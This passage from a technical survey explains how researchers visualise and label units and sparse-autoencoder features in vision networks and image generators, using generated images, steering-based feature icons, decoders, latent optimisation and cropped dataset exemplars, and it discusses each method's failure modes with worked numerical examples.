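One such class is "dog sled". DEXTER generated images and descriptions for the five units most active for this class in the second-to-last layer of a version of ResNet-50, and none of the five involved a sled. Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people labelled such units using real photographs, also classes all five as spurious. This agreement is stronger evidence than the look of the generated images, because the labels do not depend on Stable Diffusion.

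Describing a unit in words loses some of what it responds to. In one study, 100 participants compared generated images with heat maps showing which regions of real photographs mattered to the classifier. They favoured DEXTER's images for matching the subject or context, but preferred DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour. DiffExplainer is an earlier method whose prompt vectors need not correspond to words. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* calls text an information bottleneck and proposes using a unit's activation to guide the denoising directly.

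*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also searches through words, but without gradients. A language model uses a list of concepts and their scores to propose a new concept. The image generator SDXL then makes five images of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The search normally runs for ten rounds. For one unit, the list began with entries such as "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the search arrived at "weightlifting". The search can fail if it starts from unrelated concepts. One unit seemed to respond to graduation clothing, but none of the ImageNet labels on its initial list were related to that, and the search never found it.

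LINE's images often activate units less than DiffExplainer's do. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the difference to DiffExplainer's gradient search, which they say finds meaningless patterns that LINE avoids by searching through words.

In both methods, the generator fills in whatever the words don't specify. Given a prompt for a tennis ball, it may add a dog. Comparing images from different generators shows some of what each one adds. When Zaigrajew and colleagues visualised the same unit with three generators, an older version of Stable Diffusion produced photorealistic images, SDXL more stylised ones, and FLUX, a newer model, cinematic ones. This comparison would not reveal that the dog came from the generator if all three had learned from similar photographs.

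The choice of generator also affects test scores. CoSy, a benchmark for unit labels, generates its test images with SDXL. LINE scored lower on CoSy when it used FLUX, although it still outscored competing methods. The two versions of LINE did about equally well on a test without generated images.

### Decoders that rebuild an image from features

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) train a decoder to turn an encoder's patch vectors back into pixels, rather than searching for an image. The encoder, here a vision transformer, stays fixed. The decoder learns from 115,000 photographs in the COCO collection, with a penalty on the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels.

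The quality of the rebuilt images indicates how much information about the originals the encoder has kept. SigLIP and SigLIP2 share a design, but SigLIP2's training added tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden parts of an image. Images rebuilt from SigLIP2 were closer to the originals than those rebuilt from SigLIP at all four resolutions tested.

A decoder can also show how changing the features changes the image. Allakhverdov and colleagues took 1,024 photographs, made copies with red and blue swapped, and fitted a matrix that turns each original's patch vectors into those of its copy. When they applied the matrix to a new photograph's patch vectors and decoded the result, red and blue were swapped in the image. The decoder played no part in fitting the matrix. These edits alter whole patch vectors, but the same decoder could show the effect of adding one unit's direction. This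 differs from forcing on units in an image-generating model, because the encoder does not generate images itself and the decoder is added to it.

A decoder trained on squared error minimizes its error by drawing the average of all the photographs that fit the features it receives. Suppose the features recorded only that a tennis ball was present, and nine in ten photographs with a tennis ball also showed a dog, always in the same place. The best reconstruction would then be a ball beside a dog that is 90% opaque. Real encoders record far more than that, but the decoder still has to fill in whatever they discard with such averages.

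In a further experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues fitted another matrix to pairs of grey and colour photographs and used it to fill in plausible colours in new grey ones. It worked reliably for grass, sky and skin, which have predictable colours. A grey photograph doesn't contain these colours, so they come from what is usual in the photographs used for fitting. They also warn that edited features may fall in regions that the training photographs hardly cover, where the decoder can produce implausible images. Turning a unit up far beyond its usual range could easily move the features into such a region.

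### What the generator cannot draw

A learned prior can also leave out what activates a unit. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for such gaps in the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a web collection used to train all four generators, and used each generator to produce a counterpart to every image from its caption.

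They then passed the real and generated images through DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, and through an SAE with 32,000 features, which they treat as concepts. For concept k, they calculated

δ(k) = σ(average activation in generated images − average activation in real images)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal. They call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 in either direction.

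The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the plain white space on documents. All four generators failed to reproduce the white space, even when it was in the caption. Pans were missing only from Kandinsky's images. The exaggerated concepts included palm trees, wood textures in the background and the shadows under animals, which all four generators drew as nearly solid black. For every generator, the distribution of δ had a longer tail on the suppressed side, and the mismatch was larger for concepts that were rare in the real images.

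If the generator cannot draw a concept, images of it have p(x) = 0 in the objective, so log p(x) is minus infinity and no value of λ can make the search return them. The search instead returns the image that activates the unit most among those the generator can draw. If the generator cannot draw a tennis ball, every image gives the example unit an activation of 0, and the failure is obvious. If the unit also responded weakly to lemons, the result would be more misleading, because the search would produce a good picture of a lemon. Exaggeration causes the familiar error of added content. For example, a picture for a unit that responds to cats may include a heavy black shadow that has no effect on the unit.

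Trying another generator would reveal the missing pans but not the missing white space. The δ values for the two versions of Stable Diffusion had a correlation of 0.82, so the second version adds little as a check on the first. The δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a correlation of 0.41 with those for PixArt and 0.46 with those for Kandinsky.

These results come from images generated from captions, and a search guided by activation might find images that no caption produces. The method also misses any concept that DINOv2 and the SAE represent poorly. Bohacek and colleagues did not test SDXL, but Zaigrajew and colleagues report that it could not generate the abstract concept "weighted axis" and expect problems with medical and satellite images.

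### What a second reading can confirm

We can catch many of the generator's failures by feeding the finished picture back into the network and measuring the unit's activation. If the generator couldn't draw what activates the unit, the activation will usually be low. The picture of the ball and the dog gives 3.5, while nine in ten photographs in the example give 0, so the picture does activate the unit, whatever the generator added.

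The reading doesn't show which part of the picture is responsible. The table gives the activations of three possible units.

| Unit | Ball and dog | Ball alone | Dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to balls | 3.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Responds to dogs | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Needs both | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three give the same activation for this picture, so distinguishing them requires other images. For the unit in the example, removing the dog raises the activation by 0.5, and removing the ball lowers it by 3.5. A generator can help make such counterfactual pairs, provided it changes nothing else in the image. Because the search selected the picture for its high activation, measuring a high activation afterwards is not an independent test.

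Carnemolla and colleagues tested individual details by adding the most prominent cue from each of DEXTER's written reports to the prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This is more direct evidence that the classifier responds to the cue than interpreting the original picture would be. However, this test can miss a detail that the generator already draws even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

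Suppose the prompt "a tennis ball" produces a dog in nine pictures out of ten, as in the data. The average activation is then 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.55. Adding "with a dog" to the prompt lowers the average by only 0.05, to 3.5, although the dog's real effect is a decrease of 0.5. An average over five images, as in LINE, could easily miss such a small change. Asking for a tennis ball without a dog would be a better test, but Bohacek and colleagues list negation among the known failures of image generators.

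## Steering an image generator to draw its own features

The methods described so far look for an image that activates a unit. If the network generates images, a researcher can instead turn the unit on partway through and see what the network draws. This picture, called a feature icon, shows the effect of turning the unit on.

### How to make a feature icon

Many published icons come from SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate an image in one to four denoising steps. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on four of the model's blocks, which are groups of layers that take the prompt as input. Each block adds an update to the activations at every position of a 16-by-16 grid, and the SAE's directions for these updates all have length 1.

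To make an icon, they give the model an empty prompt and replace one block's update, at every position, with

γ · k · μ · d

Here d is the feature's direction, μ is its average activation when it is active, and k is the number of features the SAE allows to be active at one position. The factor k compensates for the other features, which the procedure has switched off. The strength γ is normally 1. The rest of the network then runs as usual.

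The compensation is larger than needed to match a typical update. Suppose k is 10 and every feature has an average activation of 2. A typical update adds ten directions, each multiplied by about 2. If the directions are at right angles, the update's length is 2·√10, or about 6.3. The icon's update has a length of 20. The later layers therefore receive a signal about three times as strong as usual, made of a single feature that would normally appear with nine others.

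With an empty prompt and the random seed that Surkov and colleagues used, SDXL Turbo generates something like a painting of nature, mostly green and brown. The blocks they leave unmodified still contribute to the icon, so foliage in it may have nothing to do with the feature. An image generated from the same seed and empty prompt, without steering, provides a baseline.

What an icon shows also depends on the block its feature comes from. Features from down.2.1, a block that seems to settle the composition, give icons with recognisable objects, while features from up.0.1 give textures. Surkov and colleagues left icons for two other blocks out of their case study. Those for up.0.0 were abstract and hard to relate to the images that activated the features, and most interventions in mid.0 had very subtle effects. The features in these two blocks were still mostly easy to interpret from the images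 that activated them, so a feature can be meaningful even if its icon is unreadable.

An icon can also fail because of how the generator uses its prompt. The larger SDXL model runs once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference between the two results. When Surkov and colleagues added a "tiger texture" feature to both runs, the effects counteracted each other and no tiger texture appeared. Adding the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracting it from the run without it worked best, even at half the strength.

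### Three sets of icons

CLIP can't generate images, so the icons made in 2024 for its features rely on a separate diffusion model, Kandinsky. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. An SAE trained on these embeddings supplies the feature direction. Adding this direction to the embedding of a fixed template picture gives a new embedding, from which Kandinsky generates the icon. Comparing the icon with the template shows what changed. Some features, such as those for text and fine compression artefacts, barely changed the template.

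A CLIP icon shows how Kandinsky renders a direction in CLIP's embedding, and may include details that Kandinsky adds. For the SDXL Turbo icons, the same network contains the feature and generates the image. Any detail that appears in the icon but not in the baseline image is therefore at least a real effect of that feature in that network, under those conditions.

*Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, published in 2025 by the interpretability company Goodfire, includes icons for 10,240 features from SDXL Turbo's down.2.1 block. The model drew each icon in one step from an empty prompt. Some features are surprisingly specific, such as those for Munch's "The Scream", the Bitcoin logo and the Oval Office. Surkov and colleagues note on their project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, that Goodfire used their technique.

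Other features are harder to show in a single icon. One corresponds to putting hands on the face in distress, but how this looks depends on the subject. When Goodfire applied it, a monkey used its paws and a Minecraft character used its block-shaped arms. Goodfire also found no single feature for a whole cat's head. A blend of features drew one, but the strongest of them drew a different creature when used alone.

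### How a misleading icon becomes a wrong label

To avoid naming 10,240 features by hand, Goodfire had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label each feature from three icons made with different random seeds. Readers can search the labeled map of features by keyword.

Some features encode position. Feature 770 is active only in the four corners of images, and feature 6214 only along the top border. Goodfire warns that the icons and labels of such features are "often uninterpretable or misleading", because a picture can't easily represent the abstract idea of a boundary.

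The way the icons are made suggests another reason. Surkov and colleagues' formula adds the direction at every position. If Goodfire did the same, the icon for feature 770 was generated with the "corner" signal present in the middle of the picture too. The icon would then not show where the feature is normally active, which is the information that identifies it.

The generator still has to draw something. Suppose it draws a dark ornamental border in all three icons. Claude sees only these pictures and reasonably labels the feature "picture frame". Feature 770 will then turn up in searches for frames but not in searches for position features. The label looks as definite as a correct label for a hat, so the reader can't tell that it came from an ambiguous picture.

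Comparing icons from three seeds helps rule out some accidental details, but not those the generator often adds. Suppose an irrelevant detail appears in 30 per cent of icons, whatever the feature. It would appear in all three icons for 2.7 per cent of features (0.3³), or about 276 of 10,240. If the generator added the detail 90 per cent of the time, it would appear in all three icons for 73 per cent of features.

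Goodfire could recognise the position features because it also looked at where they were active in generated images. Surkov and colleagues found a similar case in another block, where feature 1604 was active on the right-hand part of images, but turning it up or down did not have the effect they expected. Giving an automatic labeller maps of activity along with the icons would have provided some evidence against the label "picture frame".

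### What turns a feature on and what it causes

Even an icon with no added detail shows the effect of steering with a feature, whereas most labels are meant to describe what activates it. An SAE's encoder weights determine when a feature is active, while steering uses its decoder direction, and the two can differ.

A layer with two neurons shows how steering a feature differs from searching for its strongest activation. Suppose feature 1 has the decoder direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). Because these directions overlap, an encoder with weights (1, 0) for feature 1 would also respond to feature 2, with a value of 0.6. The weights (1, −0.75) avoid this, giving 1 for feature 1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for feature 2. Steering feature 1 adds a multiple of (1, 0) to the layer's activations. A search for the strongest activation would instead move them along (0.8, −0.6), which raises the feature's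 activation by 1.25 per unit of length instead of 1. The two procedures therefore give the later layers different inputs, even if those layers work the same way in both cases.

In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) measured how well a feature's effects predict what activates it, using models that describe images in words. They gave the model a plain white image, added one feature's direction at every position in the part of the model that processes images, and asked the model what it saw. The answer provides a text label for the feature but no picture of it.

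Ferrando and colleagues tested each label by having a diffusion model generate images from it and calculating the probability that such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing would give 0.5. For Gemma 3, labels from steering scored 0.675, and labels from the five photographs that activated the feature most, with heat maps of the activity, scored 0.791. Showing the model those photographs while also turning the feature up gave 0.838. The order was the same for InternVL3. Steering therefore helps identify what activates a feature, but less than example photographs do, and combining the two works best. The researchers also found background features that were labeled correctly from steering but mislabeled as animals from the photographs.

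Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, studied vision models that do not generate images, so they used a separate decoder to turn steered patch vectors back into pictures. They changed a feature only in the patches that accounted for most of its activity, whereas the empty-prompt icons are made by turning a feature on everywhere. Increasing one feature turned a bird's tail white. Judging from the photographs alone, the feature could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to birds in flight.

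They then gave a language model two new photographs and asked which one activated the feature more. Adding the steered pictures to examples with high and low activations improved accuracy in seven of eight settings, by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. The small gain is consistent with how often steering failed. When Gu and colleagues steered features of individual patches, the monitored activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. It did so 87 per cent of the time for features that summarise the whole image, which they steered through combinations of patch features.

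*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. It argues that a score based on how a feature's activity varies with some behaviour can rank features, but does not show how much editing one will change the output.

### Detecting a concept without controlling it

A feature may detect a concept reliably and still work poorly for adding or removing it. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* by trying to erase objects from generated images. They used four existing kinds of SAE, three on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one on SDXL Turbo. For each, they identified the features that were more active when an object such as a horse was present.

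They compared two ways of using these features. The usual one is to steer with a negative multiplier, which pushes the activations away from the concept. Their alternative uses the features only to find the object. Wherever a horse feature is more active than its average, the program replaces that patch's activations with those of a patch chosen at random from the patches in the same image that have no active horse feature. The generator has just produced all of the replacement activations.

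A second model, which answers questions about images, judged whether the results contained visible artefacts. Without any erasure, it found them in 2 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 per cent of those from SDXL Turbo.

| SAE | Artefacts after steering (%) | Artefacts after replacing patches (%) | Object removed by steering (%) | Object removed by replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
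| SAeUron | 57.0 | 16.3 | 87.2 | 85.4 |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8 | 15.5 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| G-SAE | 43.1 | 22.5 | 78.1 | 94.0 |
| SDXL Turbo SAE | 61.0 | 8.0 | 13.9 | 14.4 |

The same features gave much cleaner images when they were used only to locate the object. In a sample of SAEmnesia's steered images, 18 people found artefacts in 90.7 per cent and the automatic judge in 39.5 per cent, so the table probably understates the damage. On SDXL Turbo, neither approach removed many objects, and steering also spoiled most of the images.

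Cassano and colleagues trace the artefacts to activations that the generator doesn't normally produce. With the median multiplier for each SAE, between 18.8 and 83.7 per cent of the steered values fell outside the original distribution. The lengths of the activation vectors changed even more, and for SDXL Turbo none of the lengths fell within the original range. Later layers weren't trained on such inputs, so we may learn little about the concept from the resulting images.

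The experiment concerns erasure, whereas an icon adds a feature, so the result carries over only partly. A moderate addition may stay within the usual range, but the icon formula triples the length, which is reason to expect a similar problem. Weak steering, on the other hand, often leaves the picture unchanged. The strength has to fall between these extremes, and the right one can differ from feature to feature.

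Detection was also less exact than the contrast suggests. When Cassano and colleagues replaced only the patches in which SAeUron's features were active, they removed the object in 49 per cent of cases. When they also replaced the neighbouring patches, which held information about the object without activating its features, they removed it in 85 per cent. Replacement hardly reduced the artefacts for dogs and did not reduce them for humans.

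### Searching for what activates a generator's feature

Researchers can use activation maximisation to find out what activates a feature in a diffusion model. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) adapted the method and called their version latent visualisation by optimisation. They studied one layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on images in 50 artistic styles, using an existing SAE for that layer.

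The generator works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder later expands into pixels. The search changes the latent instead of the pixels, which Szokalski and Modrzejewski found to be about ten times faster. The ordinary search also needs several additions to work with diffusion.

**Active time-steps.** The model removes noise over numbered time-steps, with high numbers for the noisiest images. A feature may play different roles at different stages. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the model on its training set and counted how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each time-step. For each feature, they then made separate pictures for up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 time-steps apart, instead of for all 1,000 time-steps.

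The search starts from an image that the model generated with the feature steered at the time-steps where it is active. The search then changes the latent for 100 steps to raise the feature's activation.

**Matched noise.** At time-step t, the model expects a particular mixture of image and noise. If it receives a clean latent z, it is working under conditions that belong to a much later stage. Before each pass, the program can therefore replace z with

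√ᾱ_t · z + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is fresh random noise and ᾱ_t is a number fixed by the model's noise schedule. If ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the model receives half of the latent plus 0.87 times the noise. In practice this helped some features and harmed others, so they tried each feature with and without it and kept the better picture.

Most values in a normal latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder produces oversaturated images from values outside this range. A range penalty squares each value's distance outside the range and averages the results, so a value of 5 contributes 4 and a value of 2.9 contributes nothing. A moment penalty keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. The search also uses the familiar regularisers, such as jitter and gradient smoothing.

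Their most striking result is for SAE feature 9984. At each of its activity peaks, the search produced delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The picture for time-step 301 gave an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation, and the pictures for the other time-steps reached 7 to 8. The dataset examples had no object or texture in common. Szokalski and Modrzejewski write that these examples "clearly share" a diagonal composition, but also that the examples alone do not clearly reveal it. They probably mean that the diagonal is easy to see in the examples after looking at the optimised picture.

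Images made by turning up feature 9984 were mostly grey and beige and showed no consistent diagonal. A feature can therefore respond to a composition without producing it, at least when steered alone.

### How far to trust the diagonal

The search needed a steered starting image, because starting from random noise produced noise for every feature tested. For feature 9984, the diagonal was absent from the steered images and appeared during the search, so the starting image can't easily explain it. In other cases, the starting image may have supplied much of the content. The pictures for feature 10331 showed human figures except at one time-step, where they stayed plain and close to the steered image, with an activation of only 1.8. For another feature, strong steering already drew flowers, and the search then produced a faded floral pattern.

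Feature 9984's high activation shows that the search worked, but it doesn't show that a person has understood the feature. Szokalski and Modrzejewski ran the same search on the layer's own channels, without the SAE. One channel reached 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5, with a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Another reached 11.7, against a normal range of 2.5 to 3.5, but gave butterfly shapes at one time-step and noise at the others. They regard both results as adversarial maxima, and feature 9984 exceeded its normal range by a similar factor.

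Its consistency across seeds and time-steps is better evidence, as is its agreement with real examples. But the researchers evaluated the results entirely by eye. They chose the settings by comparing grids of images, and they liked one change because it turned the muddy texture for feature 14 into cables, which also appeared in the dataset examples. Agreement with the examples is therefore not a fully independent check on the method. The study covers one layer of one model, and the researchers calibrated the method on the first 30 channels and the first 30 SAE features. A few clear pictures from elsewhere in the SAE do not show how often the method works.

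Feature 15 of the same SAE also produced diagonal strokes in the calibration images, in green, which is another reason for caution. Both features may respond to diagonals, or this model, which was trained on painting styles, may tend to draw such strokes during the search. Mirroring the picture for feature 9984, so that the strokes run from the top right to the bottom left, and measuring the activation again would help to decide. The activation should fall if the feature responds to the direction of the composition, and stay about the same if it responds to fine coloured strokes.

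## Building a picture from real examples

Exemplar compositing requires a dataset, access to the network's activations, and a way to cut each image down to the part the unit responds to. It doesn't need a search or a generator because it starts from images that already activate the unit.

### The procedure

1. Run every image in the dataset through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
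2. Reduce the activations for each image to one score, such as their maximum or their sum.
3. Choose images by their scores.
4. Remove near-duplicates and fill the gaps with the next images on the list.
5. Locate the region of each image that is responsible for the activation.
6. Crop the image to that region, or mask everything outside it.
7. Arrange the pieces in a grid, overlay them or average them.

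Published methods use different subsets of these steps. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to SAE features in models that answer questions about images. It discards features that are active in too few distinct images, takes the images that activate each remaining feature most strongly, and finds the most active patches. Another model then labels the feature from those patches. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) shows four images for each unit, taken from the ten with high activation in a validation set. It crops each image to the region where the activation passes a threshold and darkens the rest. Choosing four images out of ten leaves some room to pick those that look most alike.

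### One unit, with invented activations

Suppose a channel in a convolutional network responds to lines that radiate like the spokes of a wheel. It has one activation at each position of a 7-by-7 grid. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Photograph | Highest activation | Sum over positions |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle wheel, close up | 9.0 | 40 |
| The same wheel a second later | 8.9 | 39 |
| Distant Ferris wheel | 8.0 | 8 |
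| Slice of orange | 6.0 | 18 |
| Rack of twelve bicycles | 5.0 | 75 |
| Parasol from above | 3.0 | 9 |
| Car with solid hubcaps | 1.0 | 2 |
| Empty beach | 0.0 | 0 |

If the picture has room for three photographs, ranking by the highest activation selects the two shots of the same wheel, plus the Ferris wheel. The second shot adds almost no information, so the researcher replaces it with the slice of orange. Ranking by the sum, again without the duplicate, selects the rack of bicycles, the close-up wheel and the orange. The Ferris wheel drops to fifth because it activates the channel at only one position.

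Next, the researcher finds which part of the photograph caused the activation. Suppose the orange gives activations of 6, 5, 5 and 2 at four neighbouring positions and 0 elsewhere. A threshold at half the maximum keeps the first three. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the positions are 32 pixels apart, so the mask leaves three 32-pixel squares visible. However, the channel's receptive field may be 150 pixels wide, so pixels outside the squares may also have contributed to the activation.

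Cropping an image to the receptive field keeps every pixel that could have affected the activation, along with many that didn't. A thresholded mask keeps a smaller region and is easier to read, but it marks where the channel was active, which only estimates which pixels caused the activation. In a convolutional network this estimate is usually reasonable, because the pixels near the centre of the receptive field have the most influence.

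The finished grid shows a bicycle wheel, a Ferris wheel and a slice of orange. All three are round and have radiating lines, so the grid doesn't show whether the unit responds to the shape, the lines or both.

### Choosing which images to show

Sampling from the whole activation range can help with that ambiguity. Most photographs barely activate a typical unit, so a random sample would contain few that activate it strongly. The researcher can instead divide the range into bands, take the same number of photographs from each band and print the activation beside each one. In the example, the car is in the lowest band above zero. Its solid hubcaps are also round but produce an activation of only 1, which suggests that the channel responds strongly only when there are spokes.

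The choice between the maximum and the sum also affects which images are selected. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, note that the sum favours images that show a channel's concept in many places. The maximum favours images with one strong, localised response, which can be harder to interpret because only a small part of the image shows the concept.

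Some methods start with a user's picture instead of a unit. Stevens and colleagues let the user highlight patches of the picture, then sum each SAE feature's activations over those patches and retrieve the dataset images that most activate the features with the largest totals. These images can contradict a meaning that seemed plausible from a few hand-picked examples. When the team looked for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, they found one that was active on Brazilian scenes, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

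### Choosing by relevance instead of activation

A strong activation may have little effect on the network's output. Achtibat and colleagues therefore developed Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), which measures how much a channel contributes to a particular prediction and where in the image that contribution comes from.

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that *VITAL* uses to weight activations. Here the backward pass starts from the score for a class instead of a unit's activation. If value i in one layer has activation a_i and feeds into value j in the next with weight w_ij, its contribution is z_ij = a_i·w_ij. With z_j as the sum of all contributions to j, and R_j as the relevance of j, the share that passes back to i is

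R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j

Suppose a class score of 6 is the sum of 4 from a channel for fur and 2 from a channel for eyes. These contributions are the channels' relevances. To isolate the eye channel, CRP sets the fur channel's relevance to zero and continues backwards through the network with the remaining 2. This produces a heat map of the pixels through which the eye channel supported the class. The heat map can also be used as a mask for cropping.

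Achtibat and colleagues also use these scores to select the examples, a method they call relevance maximisation. It ranks images by the channel's relevance, using either the sum or the maximum over positions. In the spokes example, the later layers might not use the channel to classify the slice of orange. The channel's relevance for that image would then be zero, and the orange would disappear from the picture, leaving mostly bicycles. That picture would better describe the channel's role in classification, but a reader might wrongly conclude that oranges do not activate it. Relevance maximisation is a poor way to find everything a polysemantic unit responds to, because it leaves out responses that the chosen prediction does not use.

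Choosing images by relevance rather than activation can give a more specific account of how the network uses a unit. Achtibat and colleagues found that a VGG-16 classifier was using a watermark as evidence for the class "safe". For the channels involved, the images chosen by activation suggested white strokes in general, while those chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters. One of these channels, number 361, also responded to watermarks in photographs of other classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. It also had legitimate uses, such as detecting a puma's whiskers or a spider's web. When the researchers switched off the most relevant channels one by one, they found that the watermark helped the network classify the safe but was not decisive.

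In another VGG-16, several channels responded to buttons, and their activation maps for the same photograph looked partly alike. For a photograph of a remote control, the two channels associated with round buttons supported the correct class, while a channel associated with keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed. Judged by activation alone, the channels would have seemed interchangeable.

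In a test of CRP's explanations, 25 people per method judged whether a black border had influenced a classifier's prediction. With CRP, they recognised the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it had one, and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent of the others. The next best method scored 74.9 and 52.6 per cent, respectively. The test supports using CRP to explain predictions, which is a different task from identifying everything that activates a unit.

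### Single patches for transformers

In a vision transformer, the obvious piece of an image to cut out is a patch. This matters most in early layers, according to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which trained SAEs on the layers of three vision transformers: a classifier trained on labelled images, CLIP and DINOv2. Features in early layers were often active in only a few patches of an image, sometimes in just one. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so when a feature is active in only one patch, more than 99 per cent of the photograph may be irrelevant to it. The researchers therefore displayed the most active patches together with the full images and their class labels.

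One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a single patch. A row of patches makes this rule visible. In whole photographs, which may contain dozens of corners, it would be hard to see why only some activate the feature.

To find out whether people could make sense of the features, the researchers sampled 640 of these displays per layer, mixing SAE features with ordinary neurons. They rated whether each display was interpretable without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. They scored "yes" as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and briefly explained each rating. Because the researchers' experience might have biased them, 16 students without specialist knowledge of the field repeated the task, spending about two hours each.

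In every layer, both groups found the features more interpretable than the neurons. Ratings were higher for early and late layers than for the middle ones, where some features represented things like the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point. Features and neurons were shown in the same format, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the patches helped. The evidence that patches work better than whole images comes from what the researchers observed while examining features. A rating of "yes" shows only that someone saw a pattern in the display, which may not be the pattern that activates the feature.

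Isolated patches are unsuitable for features that encode position, because a patch cut from the left edge of a photograph no longer shows where it was. The study identified these features by comparing how often each one was active at a given position with how often it was active overall. If f_p is the frequency at position p, f is the overall frequency and T is the number of positions, the score is

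I = (1/T) · Σ_p [f_p·log(f_p/f) + (1 − f_p)·log((1 − f_p)/(1 − f))]

A feature that is equally active everywhere scores 0. With four positions, a feature that is always active at one and never at the others scores about 0.56, using natural logarithms. The researchers counted any feature scoring above 0.05 as a position detector and plotted its average activation at each position. This map doesn't show what was in the photographs, which is appropriate for a feature that depends mainly on location.

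### Why the active patch may be the wrong one to crop

In later layers of a transformer, the most active patch may contain none of the pixels that caused the activation. An attention layer updates the vector h_i of each patch roughly as follows:

h_i′ = h_i + Σ_j w_ij·V·h_j

V is a matrix of learned weights, and w_ij determines how much patch i takes from patch j. The network calculates w_ij from the contents of the patches, so it does not necessarily decrease as the patches get farther apart.

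Suppose one patch shows pills, another shows bare floor, and V turns information about pills into the direction of a particular SAE feature. With a weight of 1, the pill patch would contribute 5 to that feature. If the floor patch gives the pill patch a weight of 0.8, the feature's activation at the floor patch is 4. If the pill patch gives itself a weight of only 0.1, its own activation is 0.5. Cropping to the most active patch would therefore show the floor instead of the pills.

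Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a real case like this. A CLIP feature they call "Despair" was most active at a patch of background floor. They traced this activation back to pixels showing spilled pills, and they report that the feature is active only when the pills appear together with a frowning face. A mask around the floor would therefore show nothing useful, and a mask around the pills would cut away the face, which the feature also depends on. Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but also depended on eyes and a nose.

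Their method scores each input patch's contribution to an SAE feature's activation by tracing that activation back through the encoder and the transformer, using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. To test the scores, they started with a blank image, added patches of the original in order of their scores, and measured how quickly the feature's activation returned. It returned much faster than when they added patches in order of activation, and even features that were active in the expected place showed a small improvement. An image made of a few patches on a blank background is unusual, but both orderings had this disadvantage.

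Han and colleagues checked by hand how common the problem was among the first 100 features in each layer. Before layer 9, they found few features whose most active patches were in the wrong place, and all of these were active only at the class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. The share of features with this problem peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22. With 100 features, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, and the judgements were subjective. Most features in that layer seem to be active near their evidence, but a researcher who automatically crops images for hundreds of them can expect dozens of misleading pictures.

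*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* suggests that background patches are so often involved partly because transformers use them to collect information from the rest of the image, as earlier research found. Some of these patches have unusually long activation vectors and are called outlier tokens. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested whether the location of these tokens depends on what the patch shows. They took two crops of the same photograph, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. The pixels are identical where the crops overlap, so only the position of each patch and a narrow strip of surroundings differ. The outlier tokens still often appeared in different places.

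Ro and colleagues measured this with the earth mover's distance, which treats each map as a pile of sand and calculates the average distance the sand must travel to turn one map into the other. They applied it to the class token's attention in the final layer, using 1,000 photographs. For one CLIP model, the attention on outlier tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patch widths between the two crops, compared with 2.5 for the attention on ordinary patches.

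They then scored individual SAE features in the same way. For each feature, they took the five images that activated it most, measured the distance between its activation maps for the two crops, divided that distance by the diagonal of the shared grid, and averaged the results. A feature whose single active patch moves by 5 places on a 13-by-13 grid scores 5/(13·√2), or about 0.27. The scores formed a large peak at the low end and separate peaks at the high end. Ro and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign of local information and high scores as a sign of information about the whole image.

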